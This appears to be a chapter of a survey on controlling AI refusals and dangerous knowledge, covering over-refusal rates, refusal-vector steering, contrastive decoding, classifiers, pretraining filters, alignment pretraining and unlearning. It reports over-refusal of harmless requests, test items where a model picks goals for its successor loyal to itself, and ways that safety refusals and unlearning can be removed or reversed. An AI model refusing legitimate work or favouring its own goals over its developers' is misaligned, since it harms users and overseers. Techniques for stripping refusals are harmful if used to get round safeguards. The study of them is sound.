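In August, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* presented drug-design work that the company had done with its Mythos and Opus models. The paper acknowledged that Anthropic's most capable model still blocked life-science research, so most scientists had to wait to use it for such work. Howard had already complained that Anthropic could use abilities for AI research that it withheld from others.

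By September, Anthropic had two programmes that relax limits for specific groups of users. The Cyber Verification Program relaxes the cybersecurity limits for defenders. The Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, relaxes the biology limits for professional researchers. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to a set of US organisations.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that both programmes have since expanded and that organisations can apply to use Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's enterprise customers can also use the model through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities, without joining the cybersecurity programme.

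Verification lets these professionals through without loosening the limits for everyone, but it favours people whose employers can pass the checks. An independent researcher or a student may have an equally good reason to ask but no organisation to apply through. Verification can also reduce users' privacy. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, using the model requires Anthropic to keep data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, though some customers are exempt.

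### Correcting refusals during generation

Developers can also reduce false refusals at run time, without changing the model's weights. The simplest way is to add a system prompt, but this can increase false refusals instead. When Qi and colleagues tested a published prompt designed to reduce them, the average false refusal rate rose from 32.6% to 46.4% in Llama-3-8B and from 14.8% to 22.7% in Qwen3-8B. It fell slightly in Gemma-2-9B.

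Developers can also use activation steering to reduce false refusals. While the model runs, software removes a precomputed refusal vector from its activations, which should reduce refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

Other methods adjust the model's probabilities for the next token. When a model wrongly refuses, the tokens that could begin a helpful answer are often still among its candidates. For a harmless question about killing in a video game, Qwen3-8B gave a probability of 60.8% to "I", the start of its refusal, 0.87% to "Kill", and 0.41% to "Sure".

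Qi and colleagues use this in adaptive contrastive decoding, which compares the model's predictions with and without the system prompt "Please refuse to answer me!" For each of the first few tokens of the answer, the software does the following:

1. It calculates the model's scores for every possible next token, once with the instruction to refuse and once without it.
2. It subtracts the second set of scores from the first and converts the differences into probabilities. Tokens that the instruction made more likely, such as those that begin a refusal, get high values. This is the refusal distribution.
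3. It checks whether the model was already set on refusing. Both versions must have the same most likely token, and the version without the instruction must be at least 90% as confident in its choice as the other.
4. If both conditions hold, it adds a multiple of the refusal distribution to the model's probabilities. Otherwise it subtracts that multiple.

Suppose the instruction raises the probability of "I" in the video-game example to 99%. Both versions then prefer "I", but 60.8% is less than nine-tenths of 99%, so the software subtracts the refusal distribution. When Qi and colleagues subtracted it, the probability of "Kill" rose to 90.3% and that of "Sure" to 9.7%. The model is usually about to refuse a harmful request anyway, so in that case the instruction changes little and the software strengthens the refusal.

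The table compares this method with activation steering and with SelfCD, an earlier method that subtracts a refusal distribution regardless of the request. Each figure is the average refusal rate across three sets of prompts.

| Method | Llama-3-8B, harmless | Llama-3-8B, harmful | Gemma-2-9B, harmless | Gemma-2-9B, harmful | Qwen3-8B, harmless | Qwen3-8B, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 32.6% | 99.3% | 41.2% | 99.7% | 14.8% | 99.4% |
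| Activation steering | 21.8% | 96.3% | 34.9% | 97.2% | 10.8% | 98.0% |
| SelfCD | 19.9% | 91.5% | 36.5% | 94.5% | 8.7% | 93.4% |
| Adaptive contrastive decoding | 16.6% | 99.1% | 33.0% | 99.9% | 7.9% | 99.7% |

Activation steering reduced false refusals, but Llama failed to refuse about five times as many harmful prompts as before (3.7% compared with 0.7%). The adaptive method reduced false refusals further and left the average refusal rate on harmful prompts almost unchanged. It added 2% to 5% to the time per token, while SelfCD roughly doubled it.

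The method did worse on some sets of prompts than it did on average. Llama's refusal rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful prompts, fell from 98.9% to 97.3%, and Gemma still refused 62.6% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench. The method depends on the model being less sure of its mistaken refusals than of its correct ones, so it would strengthen a mistaken refusal if the model was confident in it. Qi and colleagues tested only models with 8 or 9 billion parameters and turned off Qwen's reasoning mode, so it is unclear how well the method works for large reasoning models.

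### Classifiers and safety fine-tuning compared

Classifiers are easier to revise than the main model because a new classifier affects only what it blocks. Fine-tuning can be quick, and took minutes for some of the small models described earlier, but any change to the main model's weights can affect its other abilities, so the developer has to test those again. Anthropic built and deployed its stricter cybersecurity classifier in under three weeks, and took several weeks to rewrite the biology rules and retrain that classifier.

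So far, the classifiers on commercial models look less precise than the models' own refusals. In the biology tests by Wintermute and colleagues, GPT-5.5's classifier blocked far more routine tasks than the model itself refused. Developers chose to make such classifiers broad, so this result does not show that classifiers are inherently worse at telling requests apart. A classifier also stops the whole answer, whereas a model trained with OpenAI's safe-completions method can explain how a toxin works and leave out how to make it. If the system switches to a weaker model instead, the user still gets an answer and loses only what the stronger model would have added.

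A block is also easier to notice than a trained refusal. The user can see that a different model answered, and the developer can count the blocks. A fine-tuned model may give a vague or evasive reply that looks like ignorance, and someone has to read the reply to recognize it as a refusal. But developers can also hide run-time limits, as Anthropic did with its limits on AI development.

A classifier leaves the weights alone, so it cannot cause the kind of alignment tax that fine-tuning does, but it can still lower the scores of the product people use. This effect is unusually easy to measure with Fable and Mythos, which have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, while Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. On a test of scientific research, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2,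 and attributes the gap to tasks in which Fable's safeguards intervened.

Campos suspects that filters can also make a model paranoid, though nobody has yet run the experiment he proposes. The more certain drawback is that a classifier leaves dangerous knowledge in the model. If a harmful request gets past the classifier, the model can use all of that knowledge to answer, unless its safety fine-tuning makes it refuse.

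## Changing the pretraining data instead

If a harmful request gets past a classifier, the model can answer only with what it knows. Developers can remove text about a dangerous subject before pretraining, so that safety fine-tuning has less to override. They can also add text that makes good behaviour more likely from the start, or try to remove knowledge from the weights afterwards.

### Filtering out a subject

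Developers often report that they filter pretraining data for safety, but seldom in detail. The makers of Beam, a recent model, removed duplicates, sexual content and some personal data, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and plan filters for individual harms in later training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, described and tested a complete filter for hazardous biology. It has two stages:

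1. A language model lists technical terms from about 15,000 papers on hazardous biology. A program searches every pretraining document for these terms and keeps any document with fewer than two. About 92% of documents pass at this point.
2. A small classifier reads the other 8% and decides which to remove.

A stricter version skips the classifier and removes the whole 8%. Building and running both stages took less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model.

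The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They tested the models with four-option questions about biology that is close to weapons research but harmless in itself. In one version of the test, the prompt listed all the options together, and in the other, the researchers presented each answer separately and checked which one the model assigned the highest probability.

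| Filter | Hazardous biology, options together | Hazardous biology, options separate | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Terms only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Terms, then classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Guessing would score 25%, so the filtered models showed almost no useful knowledge when the options were presented separately. They did better when the options were presented together, perhaps because the wording of the options gave clues to the answer. In the original test, always choosing the longest option scored 46%. The researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but some clues may remain.

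Filtering did little harm to other abilities. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 1 to 2 points, while scores on a reading test rose by almost 5 points after two-stage filtering. Chance differences between training runs could explain changes of this size.

The effect of filtering also lasted through further training. Training on Wikipedia articles left the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology unchanged, while models that relied on a post-training safeguard soon regained the scores they had lost. Filtered models withstood up to 300 million tokens of training on hazardous biology text, more than ten times as much as the post-training safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues caution that this is not a large amount in absolute terms, although suitable text may be expensive to collect.

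A filtered model can still use facts supplied in the prompt. When the researchers asked 1,000 questions, each with a research abstract containing the answer, both filtered and unfiltered models did well. A search tool could therefore restore access to much of the information the filter removed. This could be useful in a closed model, because the developer could keep dual-use documents in a database that only trusted users can access.

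O'Brien and colleagues also tried to replace the missing facts with false ones by adding rewritten papers full of errors. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and further training on these papers often raised the models' scores on hazardous biology.

### Filtering single tokens

A page about hydroponic farming may contain one sentence about *E. coli*, and a document filter has to keep or discard the whole page. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens by their context, since "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. In one version, the marked tokens stayed in the input but the model was not trained to predict them, and in the other, a placeholder replaced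 them.

The placeholder worked better. The filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to using about one-thirtieth of the compute. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly and had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

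To test whether a model needs some knowledge of a subject to refuse questions about it, Rathi and Radford trained their chat models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model that had seen placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more of the other questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

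The researchers suggest that the model only had to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, which makes the boundary coarse. Probes on the filtered models were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily get the model to discuss one but refuse the other.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) add active suppression to filtering. Between ordinary training steps on filtered text, they take steps that make the model worse at predicting medical text. To match an unfiltered model, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text as one trained with filtering alone.

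Some dangerous skills are harder to separate from other subjects than medicine is. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists hacking as an unsolved case, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Another open question in the paper is whether a model could learn dangerous abilities from text that a filter correctly classifies as harmless. Experiments on small models cannot settle this, because larger models may learn more from the same text.

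### Adding text about how AI systems behave

Pretraining text also contains many stories and essays about AI systems, including ones that deceive people or seize power. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether this text affects how a model behaves when it plays an AI assistant. They compared four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters:

- **Unfiltered:** ordinary web text.
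- **Filtered:** the same text without most discussion of AI, which meant replacing about 9% of it.
- **Bad examples added:** ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave badly.
- **Good examples added:** ordinary text plus the same proportion of documents in which AI systems behave well. Many describe a system that considers a harmful action and rejects it.

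Each test question described a situation and offered two actions. In one question, the model had to choose whether to make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own goals. The researchers based the synthetic documents on 2,671 of the questions and held back another 1,503. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

| Version | Questions used for documents | Held-back questions |
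|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would score 50%, so the unfiltered model had only a weak preference, and the model with bad examples did no worse than guessing. This is weak evidence that stories about dangerous AI make models dangerous. The effect of good examples is much clearer, and it extended to the held-back questions. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions, so they may resemble each other in style as well as subject.

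Tice and colleagues then trained all four models with SFT and DPO, using data based on Olmo 3's. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, while the model trained on good examples chose it 9% of the time. Oddly, the model trained on bad examples also ended up better aligned than the unfiltered one. The post-training data mainly covered misuse, such as requests for dangerous help, and included little about deception or power-seeking. Post-training aimed at those two problems might have narrowed the gap between the models.

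Developers may not need to repeat pretraining to use this method. Adding good examples only in the final 1% of the base model's training led to a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when the examples appeared throughout.

Capability fell slightly on average, but the drop varied between tests. The average score across seven tests fell from 49% to 45% with good examples throughout, and to 47% when they were inserted late. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the score fell from 66% to 55% with good examples throughout. The researchers could not afford repeated runs, so they don't know how much of this was chance.

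Good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment, the broad change that can follow narrow training on bad behaviour. It is also uncertain whether their benefits survive a commercial developer's much longer post-training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites two studies of similar documents. In one, the documents' effects persisted through reinforcement learning. In the other, the effects tended to disappear during reasoning training, and the documents brought no clear improvement on realistic tests.

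### Why some toxic text may help

Filtering out every unpleasant page could be counterproductive if bad examples make a model easier to align. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this with toxic language in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained versions of Olmo-1B on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse.

Their explanation starts from the fact that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so some directions must overlap. They measure a feature's entanglement by its largest overlap with any other:

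**entanglement of feature i = the largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| for any other feature j**

Here each v is a direction of length 1. If the directions for toxicity and informal speech have an overlap of 0.8, subtracting one unit along the toxicity direction also removes 0.8 units of informality. With an overlap of 0.3, the same correction would remove only 0.3 units.

In a toy model with 12 features and only 4 dimensions, features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than common ones, and became less entangled as the researchers added examples of them. Li and colleagues propose that adding toxic text to a language model's pretraining data similarly makes its representation of toxicity less entangled. Post-training usually bypasses toxic components without removing them, so a clearer representation could make those components easier to avoid.

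The table gives average toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Adding toxic text to the pretraining data made the untreated model worse but improved every treated model, slightly with SFT and substantially with DPO or steering. With steering, the improvement was greatest at about 10% toxic text and shrank beyond that.

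The proposed mechanism has weaker support than the result. Probes for toxicity became only about 1 percentage point more accurate on average when toxic text made up a quarter of the pretraining data, although probes on a few attention heads improved more. Strong steering also damaged general text prediction more in the model trained on toxic text. At a similar level of damage, that model was still less toxic, scoring 8.2 against the other model's 19.8. These results come from 1-billion-parameter models, and the versions trained on toxic text also saw more text overall.

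O'Brien and colleagues suggest that their results differ from these because filtering works for precise knowledge from a small part of the corpus, such as laboratory techniques, but works poorly for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with crime. A model can be rude without specialist knowledge, and it may need examples of rudeness to recognise what to avoid.

*No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, fits this distinction. Its models still produced unsafe images after filters had removed every training image that any judge found suspicious. Further training on only safe images then made unsafe output more common. Much of a content policy concerns tendencies of this kind. If a developer removed everything about killing from the corpus, the model would not understand ordinary text, including questions about how to kill a Python process.

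### Removing knowledge after training

Machine unlearning tries to remove knowledge without a new pretraining run. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, the aim is a model whose outputs look as if it had never encountered the chosen data. One simple method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by making the unwanted text less probable. Researchers usually combine this with training on text that the model should keep:

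**quantity to minimise = loss on text to keep − λ × loss on text to forget**

A larger λ makes the model forget more but risks more damage elsewhere. Another method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's activations on unwanted text towards a random vector while limiting changes to its activations on other text.

To test the result, researchers first ask about the unwanted subject and check that other abilities remain. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues that passing such a test does not show that the information is inaccessible, because there may be another way to extract it. A model might also infer a fact from related ones. For instance, it could fail to give a woman's birthplace but retain the facts that she was born in the same town as her brother and where he was born. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) tests for such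 connections and finds that existing evaluations tend to overestimate forgetting. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), a separate paper with the same main title, recommends examining activations as well as answers, since a model can retain information that no longer appears in its answers.

Retraining a model on a subject it was made to unlearn is another way to test whether the knowledge is gone. If the model regains the subject with much less training than a model that never learned it would need, the knowledge was probably only hidden. Unlearned models often do regain it that quickly, so a lot of what researchers call unlearning is closer to suppression than erasure.

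Unlearning can also remove too much. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) found substantial losses of knowledge in neighbouring subjects that standard benchmarks had missed. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) therefore separates three kinds of text: the subject to forget, related material to keep, and general material to keep. It checks whether unlearning has affected only its target by measuring how the sensitivity of the model's weights changes for each kind of text.

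### Confining a subject to removable weights

Developers can prepare for removal during pretraining by making the model store a subject in one place. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, do this by controlling which weights each text can change:

1. They reserve a small part of every layer for the subject. In one experiment, this was 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP units.
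2. Text about the subject updates only the reserved weights.
3. For text that is clearly about something else, they switch the reserved weights off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
4. Text of uncertain subject trains the whole network as usual.
5. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

The method is meant to tolerate labelling mistakes, which are common. Shilov and colleagues report that when O'Brien's classifier for hazardous biology was set to catch 98% of relevant documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. If a filter misses a document, the whole model learns from it. With reserved weights, a missed document mostly updates the part of the model that already handles the subject, and the researchers later delete that part.

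The researchers tested the method by removing knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. At any given level of general performance, the method removed more of this knowledge than filtering did, but training needed about 6% more computing to reach that level. They then measured how much biology text each model needed to match one that had learned the subject normally.

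| Method | Biology text needed |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million tokens |
| Removable weights | 92 million tokens |

By this measure, removing the weights was about as lasting as never training the model on the text. The model was tiny by commercial standards, but *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports that a similar method gave results close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The method gives subjects such as virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics separate modules, so one training run can produce versions with different combinations of knowledge. Producing five versions this way took a fifth as much training as pretraining a filtered model for each.

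*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning. When software detects an unintended behaviour in an example, training on that example updates only a removable set of added weights.

### Comparing the options

The best choice depends on what the developer wants to change and how often the policy is likely to change.

| Option | Reversibility | Precision | Cost of revising the policy | Loss to legitimate users |
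|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Requires training on the missing text | Good for technical subjects, limited by the classifier | Usually a new pretraining run | The whole subject, unless the prompt supplies it |
| Adding good examples | Uncertain after long post-training | Shapes broad tendencies | Low if added late | A few points on general tests |
| Unlearning | Often easy, even by accident | Can damage neighbouring subjects | A short training run | The subject and some related knowledge |
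| Removable weights | Immediate for a developer who keeps the module | Tolerates some labelling errors | Low for subjects chosen in advance | Small if approved users get the module |

Being able to restore removed knowledge helps a developer who has removed too much, but it is a weakness in an open model if anyone else can restore it as easily. When the knowledge is stored in a removable module of weights, the developer can switch the module back on, but someone who receives the model without it has to train the model on the subject again.

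Policies also change faster than companies pretrain models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that data curation, unlike prompts and run-time filters, requires large datasets, substantial computing and access to the training process. Each of Tice and colleagues' full pretraining runs took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, for models far smaller than commercial ones. A developer who found that a pretraining filter had removed ordinary virology could not correct the mistake as quickly as Anthropic revised its biology classifier.

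Filtering also withholds knowledge of a subject from both vaccine researchers and attackers. An access programme can turn off a classifier for approved biologists, but it cannot restore knowledge that the model never learned. To provide that knowledge, the developer would have to supply the missing documents with each request, give approved users a removable module that contains it, or maintain a second model trained on the full corpus.
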